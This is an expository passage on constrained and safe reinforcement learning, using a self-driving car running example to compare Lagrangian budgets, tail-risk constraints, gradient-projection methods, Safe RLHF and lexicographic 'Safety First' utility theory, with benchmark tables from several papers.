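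Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine tasks in which simulated robots had to run without exceeding a speed or reach goals without entering unsafe areas. They set a budget of 25 units of cost per episode and used five random seeds. Over the last 100 rounds of training, CSPO stayed within the budget on all nine tasks. PPO-Lag, the ordinary primal-dual version of PPO, exceeded it on four, by up to 22%. On one navigation task, CSPO had a return of 23.8 and PPO-Lag 21.8, both within the budget. On one of the running tasks, several other methods had higher returns than CSPO without exceeding the budget. CSPO depends on good estimates of the cost's gradient, which are hard to get when unsafe events are rare.

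An older method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, is designed to avoid violations by checking each update before making it. CPO approximates the return and the cost in a small region around the current policy. It searches that region for the best policy whose predicted cost is within the budget, and shortens the step if the new policy fails a check. CPO has theoretical guarantees during training, but only under idealised assumptions. Its predictions can be wrong, and the calculations take a lot of computing power. In Belouadah and colleagues' tests, CPO finished above the budget on at least four of the nine tasks. Later work mostly moved to simpler primal-dual methods, which often perform as well or better.

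### Limits of an average budget

A budget on expected cost allows some trips to be much more dangerous than others. The coin-tossing car has an average crash rate of 1%, but a passenger on a fast trip faces a risk of 2%. If a tenth of trips are in the rain, a car that never crashes in dry weather can crash on one rainy trip in ten and still meet the budget. Training may even favour such a policy, because the policy takes risks where they gain the most speed.

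One option is to let the multiplier vary with the state. Feasible Actor-Critic, an earlier method described in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), replaces the single λ with a function λ(s). The weight can then be high in the rain and low on a dry, empty road. A designer could also set a separate budget for each kind of weather, but would then have to decide which differences between trips matter.

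The budget also doesn't limit crashes during training. A primal-dual algorithm raises λ only after the cost has exceeded the budget, so it has to observe violations to correct them. Yan and colleagues note that constraints on expected cost can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from training. Early violations do no harm in a simulator, but they rule out training from scratch on a public road. Unfamiliar conditions remain a problem after training, because λ has usually stopped changing by then.

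Very rare crashes remain hard to learn from. With a budget of one crash per million kilometres, λ falls slightly in the many updates without a crash and jumps after a single crash. The designer doesn't have to calculate the penalty of about 13 million points, but λ would still have to reach that level, which would make the rewards just as noisy.

Finally, the designer has to choose the budget d. A crash rate is easier to discuss than a penalty in points, because the designer can compare it with accident statistics. A budget per kilometre is usually more sensible than one per trip, because a car can meet a per-trip budget by covering less distance. The choice of d also implies a rate at which speed is traded for crash risk. In the example with intermediate speeds, raising the budget from 1% to 1.1% would allow the car to drive about 0.35 m/s faster, in line with the multiplier of 3.54. The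 designer can therefore compare the multiplier at the end of training with the monetary value of a crash.

Setting d to zero doesn't avoid the choice. If the cost is never negative, λ can never fall, so a single crash caused by another driver keeps it higher for the rest of training. The theory behind Belouadah and colleagues' method also assumes that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero. Putting safety strictly before speed requires a different method.

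### Limiting bad trips

If a trip's cost is 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the chance of a crash. Other constraints become useful when the cost can take many values. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds per trip that a car spends too close to the vehicle in front. One car tailgates for one second on every trip, while another tailgates for 100 seconds on only one trip in every 100. Both average one second per trip, so any budget on expected cost allows either both cars or neither.

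Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, set out two alternatives. If D is the total cost of a trip and m is the most that one trip should cost, a chance constraint limits how often a trip exceeds m:

P(D > m) ≤ α

With m at ten seconds and α at 0.5%, the steady car passes and the occasional tailgater fails, because 1% of the tailgater's trips exceed the limit. But a chance constraint doesn't measure how far a trip exceeds the limit. With α at 1%, the tailgater would pass even if it tailgated for an hour on each of those trips.

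Tail-risk constraints take the size into account. The best known uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst trips, such as the worst 5%. This average is one second for the steady car and 20 seconds for the tailgater. Jiang and colleagues use a related form, which limits the average amount by which trips exceed m:

E[max(0, D − m)] ≤ β

For the steady car this average is zero, and for the tailgater it is 0.9 seconds.

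To train with such constraints, Jiang and colleagues add the cost so far to the state, so that the car can drive more carefully once that cost is close to the limit. They also penalise only trips that exceed the limit, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian penalises all cost. They prove that a large enough penalty of this kind always leads to a policy whose expected cost is within the budget.

In their small example, two routes each earn 8 points at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 points at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. The ordinary method needs a weight of about 2.6 to make the third route the best choice, while theirs has the advantage of needing only 1.1. With a small amount of forced random choice, both methods then earn 4 points on average. But if the limit applies to expected cost, taking an expensive route on half of all trips would also meet it and earn 5.5 points. Neither method finds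 this mix because both end up with a fixed weight, as in the example with two speeds.

Tail constraints are also harder to estimate. An average over the worst 5% of trips uses only one trip in twenty, so the algorithm needs far more trips to estimate it as precisely as an average over all trips.

### Results from driving simulators

In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) applied the primal-dual idea to DQN. DQN learns from stored experience, so when λ changes, combined rewards already stored have the wrong weight. Their algorithm, SafeDQN, therefore trains one network to estimate return and another to estimate cost, and applies λ only when it chooses an action. The paper prints the combination with a plus sign, although cost has to lower an action's score.

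SafeDQN was tested on six tasks in the traffic simulator SUMO against baselines including RCPO+, a version of PPO with an adjustable multiplier. The allowed cost was 0.1% for SafeDQN and 1% for RCPO+.

| Task | Crashes, DQN | Crashes, PPO | Crashes, RCPO+ | Crashes, SafeDQN | Return, PPO | Return, SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% | 141 | 150 |
| Right turn | 30% | 10% | 4% | 0% | 111 | 156 |
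| Roundabout | 4% | 18% | 6% | 0% | 118 | 44 |
| Highway driving | 20% | 20% | 16% | 18% | 144 | 107 |
| Highway merge | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 45 | 5 |
| Highway split | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 148 | 132 |

SafeDQN had no crashes on five tasks, but on the highway its crash rate was 180 times the limit. The zeros may understate the true crash rates, because Schmidt and colleagues took the safest test results from each training run and reported the one with the highest return. Even without that selection, 400 crash-free drives, 100 in each of four runs, are compatible with a true crash rate of about 0.75%, well above 0.1%.

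The highway crashes more likely came from poor risk estimates than from a weak penalty. On the highway, only 21% of the actions that the cost network rated as high-risk led to an immediate crash, compared with 88% to 98% on the other tasks. A combined reward would have made this weakness harder to find. The penalty was large, since the multiplier λ started at 100 and could fall by at most 0.001 per update, or about 1 over the whole run. The reward itself deducted another 100 for a crash, while driving at full speed earned only 1 point per step. Because λ could hardly fall, SafeDQN worked much like an agent with a large fixed penalty, which may also explain its low returns at the roundabout and the merge.

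Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, added a second constraint to the usual budget. For this constraint, a network predicts whether the car will stay in safe states over its next five steps, with safety judged by factors such as speed, heading and time to collision. Each constraint has its own multiplier. They tested the trained policies on 20 MetaDrive maps not used in training.

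| Method | Reached the destination | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lag (one budget) | 63% | 2.56 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic (multiplier varies by state) | 68% | 3.29 |
| Long and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

The ordinary budget reduced the cost by 83% but made the car slightly less likely to arrive. With the short-term constraint, the car did better on both measures, probably because the constraint signals danger before a collision, as a dense safety term does in a single reward. The multiplier that varies by state did no better on cost than the single one, although the two methods also use different learning algorithms. Hu and colleagues don't list the budget among their settings, so we can't tell which drivers met it. A car can also reach its destination without driving safely. In a separate test on sharp left turns, unconstrained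 PPO arrived in all 50 drives but had an average cost of 3.7.

*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added a signal from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to constrained training, with mixed results. The catastrophe rate fell by 12.2 percentage points on MetaDrive's hard setting but rose on the easy one. The test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so the improvement might not carry over to new roads. In a separate racing task, no CLIP score rose before a collision, and the multiplier had almost no measurable influence, so including a multiplier evidently doesn't guarantee that it will do much to make the car safer. The cost in that task depended largely on how far the car got, which is a further reason to set a budget per kilometre.

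### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Developers of language models have used the same split. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and a single score for helpfulness and harmlessness again fixes an exchange rate between them. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how PPO then maximises the expected reward while λ adjusts to keep the expected cost below a limit. Ideally the limit would apply to every possible answer, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks, so researchers limit the average instead. Many harmless answers can therefore offset a few very harmful ones. HC-RLHF, one of the successors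 that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists, replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. The same paper's own method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

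## When an update improves speed and worsens safety

Training changes a policy network in small steps, whether it uses a fixed weight on safety or a budget. At each step, the algorithm estimates two gradients from recent drives. The reward gradient g_r is the direction in which a small parameter change raises the expected return fastest, and the cost gradient g_c is the direction in which it raises the expected cost fastest. If the two point in similar directions, the change that adds the most speed also adds crashes.

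### One step with two parameters

A small parameter change v alters the return by roughly the inner product ⟨g_r, v⟩ (the sum of the products of matching entries) and the cost by roughly ⟨g_c, v⟩. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines gradient conflict as a positive inner product of g_r and g_c, because a small step along g_r then raises the cost as well as the return.

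Suppose a policy has only two parameters, the first setting how fast the car drives and the second how closely it follows other vehicles. The reward gradient is g_r = (1, 0) because only speed earns reward, and the cost gradient is g_c = (0.8, 0.6) because both speed and close following lead to crashes. Their inner product is 0.8, so the gradients conflict.

| Update | Direction | Change in return | Change in cost |
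|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient alone | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.8 |
| Combined reward, weight 0.5 on cost | (0.6, −0.3) | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Projection | (0.36, −0.48) | +0.36 | 0 |

The combined update is g_r − 0.5·g_c, and it still makes the car less safe. Projection removes from g_r the part that points along g_c:

g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩/‖g_c‖²)·g_c = (1, 0) − 0.8·(0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48)

The car now drives a little faster and leaves a larger gap, so its cost stays the same. The update keeps 36% of the original gain. Part of the loss comes from the shorter step, whose length is 0.6 instead of 1.

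The projected update is the same as a combined update with a weight of 0.8 on cost. A weighted sum can therefore match projection in any single step, but projection recalculates the weight at every step. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) derives the range of weights that improve both objectives, which here runs from 0.8 to 1.25. If the cost gradient doubles in length, the range becomes 0.4 to 0.625, and a weight of 1, which worked before, now lowers the return. A weight fixed before training can't adjust to such changes.

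### What "to first order" leaves out

The changes in the table are correct only to first order. A gradient gives the slope at the current parameters, and the slope changes as the parameters move. If L is the fastest rate at which the cost gradient can change, a step of size α in direction v changes the cost by at most

α·⟨g_c, v⟩ + ½·L·α²·‖v‖²

Projection makes the first term zero but not the second. With L = 1 and α = 1, the cost can rise by up to 0.18, half the expected gain in return. With α = 0.1, the possible rise shrinks to 0.0018, against an expected gain of 0.036. Smaller steps therefore make the error much smaller relative to the gain, but it can still add up over thousands of updates.

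The gradients are also only estimates. When crashes are very rare, the cost gradient depends almost entirely on what the network has already learned about danger. If the estimated cost gradient is wrong, projection removes the wrong part of the update.

### Correcting the cost and improving both objectives

Fan and colleagues correct the drift with a second term, which moves the policy down the cost gradient if the cost is over budget and up if it is under, in proportion to the difference. In the example, with the constant of proportionality set to 1, a car 0.2 over its budget gets the update (0.2, −0.6), which cuts the cost by 0.2 and still raises the return by 0.2. A car 0.2 under its budget gets (0.52, −0.36), which raises the cost by 0.2 and the return by 0.52.

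Fan and colleagues prove, for problems with finitely many states and actions, that raising the cost can be necessary. If every policy with the highest possible return exceeds the budget, the best permitted policy uses the full budget. But the update doesn't check whether this condition holds. If the fastest way of driving is already safer than the budget requires, the correction still raises the cost and turns a limit on crashes into a target. Fan and colleagues tested the method on one robot navigation task, where it earned more reward than two other methods and kept the cost close to the limit.

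Hao and colleagues' method aims to improve both objectives at every step where they conflict. It removes the part of the reward direction that increases risk and the part of the safety direction that lowers the return. Then it adds the two remainders, weighted so that both contribute equally. In the example, the result is (0.18, −0.54), which raises the return by 0.18 and lowers the cost by 0.18. Hao and colleagues prove that both objectives improve if the gradients are exact and the step size is below a limit that depends only on how fast the gradients change.

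They also replace the usual cost with a learned risk score between 0 and 1 that rises as a likely violation gets closer.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) adapts the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Désidéri published in 2012 for problems with several objectives. The adapted method restricts updates to those that make neither objective worse and picks the one closest to the combined update. With a weight of 0.5 on cost, this gives the projected update (0.36, −0.48) again. A weight of 1 gives (0.2, −0.6), which already improves both objectives, so it stays unchanged. A weight of 2 gives (−0.6, −1.2), which lowers the return, so the method changes it to (0, −1.2).

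Li and colleagues apply this to the car's actions rather than the network's parameters. During training, their algorithm, COX-Q, looks for better actions by trying ones somewhat different from those the policy would choose. When the expected cost is already over the limit, it changes the action in a way that avoids the conflict. It can also make the change smaller to keep the expected cost within the limit. This is meant to limit crashes both during and after training.

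### Blending by distance from the budget

Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, vary the weights of the two gradients with the policy's average cost. The weight on safety is

w_c = 1/(1 + exp(−k·(cost − m)))

and the weight on reward is 1 − w_c. The designer places m somewhat below the budget, and k sets how abruptly the weights change. With a budget of 25, m = 20 and k = 0.5, the weight on safety is below 1% at a cost of 10, 50% at 20 and 92% at 25. The policy therefore begins to favour safety before it exceeds the budget.

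When the gradients conflict, KFCPO projects only the safety direction, removing the part that would lower the return. If we ignore the method's rescaling of the gradients, the update in the example is (1 − w_c)·(1, 0) + w_c·(0, −0.6). With equal weights, this still raises the cost by 0.22, and the cost falls only if w_c is above about 0.69. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that the update can still include a part that works against safety, and consider this acceptable while the policy is well within its budget. They report returns 10.3% to 50.2% higher than the best baseline that respected the limit.

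### Requiring a share of the possible cost reduction

CPO checks each update against the budget. When no nearby policy meets the budget, CPO ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows with a small example how this can go wrong. A driving version of it is a car that often crashes while overtaking because it pulls back in too early. The quickest way to reduce crashes is partly to overtake less, so the car may stop overtaking before it has learned to do it safely.

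SB-TRPO asks for only a share β of the largest cost reduction available in one step. It calculates the best step for reward, Δ_r, and the best step for safety, Δ_c, each within a region where the estimates are still reliable. The update mixes the two:

Δ = (1 − μ)·Δ_r + μ·Δ_c

where μ is the smallest number between 0 and 1 that achieves the required reduction. For an idealised version with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that training approaches the lowest possible cost and the highest return available at that cost, provided β is between 0 and 1.

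A single step can still lower the return. With steps of length 1 and β = 0.75, the two-parameter example gives (−0.55, −0.52), so the cost falls by 0.75 and the return by 0.55. A step is guaranteed not to lower the return only when the gradients don't conflict. Mixing two precalculated steps is also a shortcut that can lower the return more than necessary. The best step of length 1 with the same cost reduction would lower it by only 0.20.

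Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on seven simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In five of them, a small robot circles inside a boundary, pushes a box or drives to a goal among hazards. In the other two, a walking or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. They compared SB-TRPO with ten baselines, using five random seeds and a cost limit of zero. The table lists four of the baselines, including PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, which adjust a Lagrange multiplier, and P3O, which uses a penalty that rises to a fixed maximum. Each cell gives the share of episodes without violations, then the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero.

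| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | CPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% / 7.5 | 86% / 7.5 | 81% / 11 | 99% / 0.96 | 94% / 7.1 |
| Point Push | 79% / 0.33 | 59% / −0.29 | 78% / −0.49 | 77% / −1.2 | 78% / 0.23 |
| Car Push | 71% / 0.38 | 65% / −0.13 | 89% / −0.19 | 93% / −1.3 | 76% / 0.29 |
| Point Goal | 68% / 1.6 | 47% / 1.3 | 79% / 0.09 | 86% / −1.3 | 64% / −0.02 |
| Car Goal | 66% / 1.4 | 45% / 1.2 | 75% / 0.23 | 82% / −0.73 | 52% / 0.36 |
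| Hopper Velocity | 100% / 860 | 58% / 510 | 60% / 72 | 100% / 880 | 98% / 110 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% / 48 | 57% / 18 | 33% / 1.3 | 99% / −3.8 | 88% / 94 |

SB-TRPO combined safety and return well on every task, but it wasn't always the best. CPO was usually at least as safe, but its return was often negative, which in the goal tasks means that the robot tended to move away from its goal. The directions of the two methods' updates help explain the difference. On Car Circle, CPO's updates were mostly at 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, while SB-TRPO's were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees and so still raised the return.

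Part of SB-TRPO's advantage comes from the zero limit, under which the multiplier in PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag can never fall. Wagner and colleagues also gave four baselines a limit of 15. With that limit, RCPO, another multiplier method, completed 71% of Point Goal episodes safely with a return of 1.0, not far from SB-TRPO's 68% and 1.6. On the swimming task, however, all four baselines had almost no safe episodes with the limit of 15.

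### The trade-off that remains in SB-TRPO

Choosing β still means trading safety against return. Wagner and colleagues varied β from 0.6 to 0.9 and found an almost linear trade-off, with higher values giving more safety and less return. They give exact figures for two values of β in a variant that estimates the gradients using learned value networks.

| Task | β = 0.75 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 40% / 5.9 | 62% / 2.3 |
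| Point Goal | 51% / 5.0 | 69% / 1.7 |
| Car Circle | 96% / 10.2 | 99% / 8 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 100% / 0.67 | 98% / 18 |

On Car Goal, the small increase in β raised the share of safe episodes by 22 percentage points but cut the return by more than half. Unsafe episodes count as zero, so the return per safe episode (the return divided by the share of safe episodes) fell even more sharply, from about 15 points at β = 0.75 to under 4 at β = 0.8. The swimming task shows the opposite pattern, but its results vary so much between seeds that this could be chance.

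A designer also can't tell from β alone whether the crash rate will be acceptable. With β = 0.75, the version in the main comparison completed 66% of Car Goal episodes safely with a return of 1.4, while the variant, which differed only in how it estimated the gradients, completed 40% safely with a return of 5.9. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards when the robot is in use.

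### Results with a learned risk score

Hao and colleagues tested their method, CCPO, on four Safety Gymnasium tasks in which different robots drive or walk to a goal among hazards. They compared it with seven constrained baselines, using five random seeds. Among the baselines, PCRPO also projects conflicting gradients, and FRI learns which states are safe. Each table cell gives the violation rate, then the return, over the last tenth of training.

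| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |
| CPO | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 26.1% / 17.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 46.5% / 19.3 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 17.6% / 3.3 |
| FOCOPS | 61.8% / 9.2 | 62.4% / 13.1 | 7.8% / 9.9 | 8.1% / 1.9 |
| CUP | 41.1% / 21.0 | 16.5% / −1.4 | 2.1% / 17.5 | 15.2% / 4.0 |
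| P3O | 17.4% / 6.8 | 12.6% / 7.8 | 1.8% / 18.2 | 7.3% / 0.6 |
| PCRPO | 42.8% / 22.0 | 11.9% / 24.9 | 16.8% / 8.8 | 6.6% / 15.2 |
| FRI | 4.8% / 18.1 | 6.6% / 30.7 | 8.3% / 10.1 | 83.6% / 25.9 |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and almost the lowest on the fourth, with returns close to the best on most of them. The learned risk score probably explains this better than projection alone, because PCRPO also uses projection and its violation rate on PointGoal was almost nine times as high. Methods such as CPO and PPO-Lag limit the average cost rather than the violation rate, so the comparison partly reflects different aims. On RacecarGoal, CCPO's extra safety came with a lower return than that of CPO, PCRPO or FRI.

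Hao and colleagues also trained a simulated car to brake for a fixed obstacle. Both CCPO and CPO stopped in time from all 15 starting positions, but CCPO's average driving cost was 1.05% above the optimum, while CPO's was 39.44% above. There was no other traffic, so the test is weak evidence about highway driving.

### A test in traffic

Most tests of these methods use robots among obstacles that don't react as drivers do, but Li and colleagues also trained cars in the SMARTS simulator to overtake on a two-lane highway and to cross two kinds of junction without traffic lights. After 512,000 training steps, they tested each car on 2,000 drives per task.

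The most informative comparison is with a version of ORAC, an earlier exploration method. Li and colleagues gave it the same way of estimating cost, so the two methods differ mainly in how they explore.

| Task | Method | Collisions | Off the road | Ran out of time | Collisions and road departures in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway overtaking | ORAC | 97 | 3 | 887 | 3,215 |
| Highway overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 4 | 0 | 1,665 |
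| Intersection | ORAC | 18 | 1 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 28 | 5 | 86 | 3,837 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 0 | 5 | 1,794 |

On the highway, the trained COX-Q car was no safer than the ORAC car, but it always finished in time, while the ORAC car ran out of time on 44% of its drives. Better exploration removed unnecessary caution and halved the number of accidents during training. The differences at the junctions are small enough to be due to chance, and Li and colleagues trained each method only once.

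COX-Q still collided on about 5% of its highway drives. Each collision adds 10 to the cost, so the average cost without discounting was about 0.5 per drive, or 50 times the limit of 0.01. Li and colleagues attribute the many collisions to the simulator, in which other vehicles change lanes instantly and without signalling.

Gradient conflict isn't always the main obstacle. In the robot navigation tasks, COX-Q encountered conflicting gradients in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and its exploration made little difference. The larger problem was that the algorithm underestimated the cost early in training because violations were rare.

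### When speed and safety can't be separated

The two-parameter car can become faster without becoming less safe because it can also leave a larger gap. The car in the earlier example chooses only its speed, so any increase in speed raises the crash rate, and the two gradients always point the same way.

Projection removes the whole update, so the car keeps its starting speed. Fan and colleagues' correction moves it to 27.1 m/s, where it uses all of its 1% crash budget. CCPO switches to reducing risk alone when reward and safety are almost directly opposed, so the car slows to about 20 m/s. SB-TRPO slows it to about the same speed. KFCPO removes nearly all of the safety direction, so almost nothing stops the car from speeding up, even beyond its crash budget.

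Real networks seldom have exactly parallel gradients, but the gradients tend to get closer to parallel as a policy approaches the Pareto frontier, because fewer changes improve both scores. A better update can bring a car to the frontier more steadily or with fewer crashes on the way, but it can't move the frontier. If other vehicles change lanes without warning, a car has to hang back or accept some collisions, and only better information or a different road would change that.

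## Putting safety strictly first

With a weight or a budget, a car accepts some extra danger if it gains enough speed. Some designers instead want the car to compare its options on safety first and consider speed only when two options are equally safe. This is called a lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries sort words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A single reward can't express such an order in general, because it gives every harm a finite weight that enough extra speed can offset.

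### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

Richard Sutton proposed that people can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which preferences the hypothesis covers. One of its examples is a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Whether one number can represent all three depends on how the designer ranks the possible results, not on the number of aims.

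Bowling and colleagues build on a theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 99% chance of arriving and a 1% chance of crashing. The theory has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
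- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the better of two lotteries always has the higher expected utility. Here each outcome is a whole drive. To split a drive's utility into a reward for each step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about timing. Without discounting, this axiom holds if the designer doesn't mind which of two equally likely drives begins with an extra event, such as one more second at full speed. The reward hypothesis, as they interpret it, holds if and only if preferences satisfy all five axioms.

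### Continuity as a price on crashes

Suppose a designer ranks a fast, safe trip above a slow, safe trip, and both above a crash. By continuity, there is a probability p at which a gamble between the fast trip and the crash is exactly as good as the slow trip:

p·u(fast) + (1 − p)·u(crash) = u(slow)

Rearranging gives

u(fast) − u(crash) = (u(fast) − u(slow)) / (1 − p)

If the designer is indifferent between the slow trip and the gamble when the risk of a crash is one in a million, then crashing is a million times as bad as arriving late, with both measured against the fast trip. This ratio is finite. It could be infinite only if p were 1, but then the gamble would be the fast trip, which the designer prefers to the slow one. The break-even crash rate is the same kind of number as the one-in-a-million risk, but it is calculated from a reward instead of from someone's preferences.

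### The Safety First axiom

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, examine what happens when one outcome is too bad for any such price. Applied to the car, their Safety First axiom makes every lottery with any chance of a crash worse than every lottery without one. For all crash-free lotteries p and q, and every ε above zero,

ε·crash + (1 − ε)·p ≺ q

where ≺ means "is worse than". Here p could be the fastest trip imaginable and q the slowest.

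Putting safety strictly first breaks continuity. Let p be a fast, safe trip and q a slow, safe one, and consider a gamble that gives p with probability α and a crash otherwise. For every α below 1, the gamble includes some risk of a crash, so it is worse than q. At α = 1 it is p, which is better than q. No value of α makes the gamble and q equally good, but continuity requires one that does.

Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity for crash-free outcomes, so the designer can still trade speed against comfort. They also keep the other three axioms. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that under those three axioms, a list of numbers compared lexicographically can take the place of a single utility. His theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. With Safety First, two numbers are enough. A crash has the utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has (0, u), where u measures how good it is. A trip that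 stays safe with probability α, and has an expected utility of u if it does, therefore has

(α − 1, α·u)

The first number ranks trips by their probability of safety. If two trips are equally safe, α is the same for both, so the second number ranks them by u.

For example, let u be the average speed in m/s. A trip at 20 m/s with a 1% crash risk has the utility (−0.01, 19.8), and a trip at 30 m/s with the same risk has (−0.01, 29.7), so the faster trip is better. A trip at 60 m/s with a risk of 1.01% is worse than both. The axiom only compares risky trips with crash-free ones, but independence extends it to trips that all carry some risk. Two trips with risks of 1% and 2% share a 1% chance of crashing. Independence lets the designer ignore that shared part and compare a trip that never crashes with one that sometimes does.

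When Shakerinava and colleagues apply the utility to a sequence of events, a drive that ends in a crash has the utility (−1, 0) however far the car got. Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested instead let the car keep what it earned before crashing. But the two-part utility treats all crashes as equally bad, so a car that can't avoid a collision has no reason to scrape a barrier instead of hitting a pedestrian, unless the designer adds further levels of harm.

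### A best policy without coin tosses

In a constrained MDP, the best policy may have to choose at random, and it may depend on where the car starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic order avoids both problems in a finite MDP if every component of the utility is discounted. The proof first restricts each state to the actions that give the best achievable value on safety. Every policy that uses only these actions is equally safe, so finding the fastest one is an ordinary MDP problem, which always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and doesn't depend on the starting state.

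With a budget, one can't rule out actions state by state in this way, because a car that takes less risk in one place can take more in another. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which a budget violates independence as well as continuity, and the car with two speeds shows the same effect. Driver A chooses between the speeds by coin toss and just meets the 1% budget. Driver B always drives fast and crashes on 2% of trips, which exceeds the budget, so A is preferable. If each of them makes only half the trips and a slow driver who never crashes makes the other half, the mix with A averages 22.5 m/s and crashes on 0.5% of trips, while the mix with B averages 25 m/s and crashes on 1%. Both mixes are within the budget, so the faster one, with B, is preferable. Under Safety First, A is preferable in both comparisons.

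The proof doesn't fully cover this application because it assumes that safety is discounted too, while the utility that follows from Safety First counts a crash fully whenever it happens. With discounting, a car could prefer a likely crash late in the drive to a less likely one early on. For a drive with a fixed number of steps, this is easy to fix by working backwards from the last step and choosing the lexicographically best action at each one. The policy is still deterministic, but the state has to include the time left.

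### When several rewards reduce to one

Safety First shows that some preferences don't fit a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a broader result about tasks with several reward functions R₁, …, R_k and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns. The rule could be a lexicographic order, a budget or something else. If any single reward ranks all policies in the same way, then so does a weighted sum

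w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂ + … + w_k·R_k

The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less because of discounting. The expected return under any reward is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so it is a linear function of them. Suppose a single reward R reproduces the ranking. Two policies with equal returns on all of R₁ to R_k rank equally, so they also have equal returns on R. Because policies can randomise, the possible frequencies fill a continuous region, and any move within it that leaves the k returns unchanged also leaves the return on R unchanged. Since the return on R is linear, it must be a weighted sum of the k returns, apart from a possible constant.

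A lexicographic order doesn't correspond to any weighted sum. Suppose a sum deducts a million m/s for each percentage point of crash risk. A policy that is 10 m/s faster still scores higher if it adds less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point of risk, whereas strict priority ranks the safer policy first. A larger weight on safety only lowers that threshold. If speed has no weight, two equally safe policies score the same, even if one is faster. Skalse and Abate's result has exceptions where safety alone determines the ranking, for example because speed and safety are exact opposites. They show that a budget can't be written as one reward either, with a few exceptions.

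A single reward can still produce the safest driving in some cases. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly, but it is much easier to find a reward that makes one particular policy optimal. In a fixed environment, a designer can give 0 for the action the desired policy takes in each state and −1 for all other actions. This works for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, but the designer has to know the policy already.

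A large enough collision penalty can also work. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so if some are less safe than the safest, there is a smallest gap in risk between them and the safest. Suppose this gap is two crashes per million trips and the most speed a car could gain by taking more risk is 10 m/s. Any penalty above 10/0.000002, or 5 million m/s per crash, then makes the fastest of the safest policies optimal. If a change in traffic narrows the gap to 0.2 crashes per million trips, the penalty has to exceed 50 million. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

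Skalse and Abate chose the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies it does find. This is a good reason, but it matters less to a designer who only needs a reward that leads to acceptable driving on a known road. A very large penalty also makes the reward too noisy to learn from when crashes are rare.

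### Learning with a strict order

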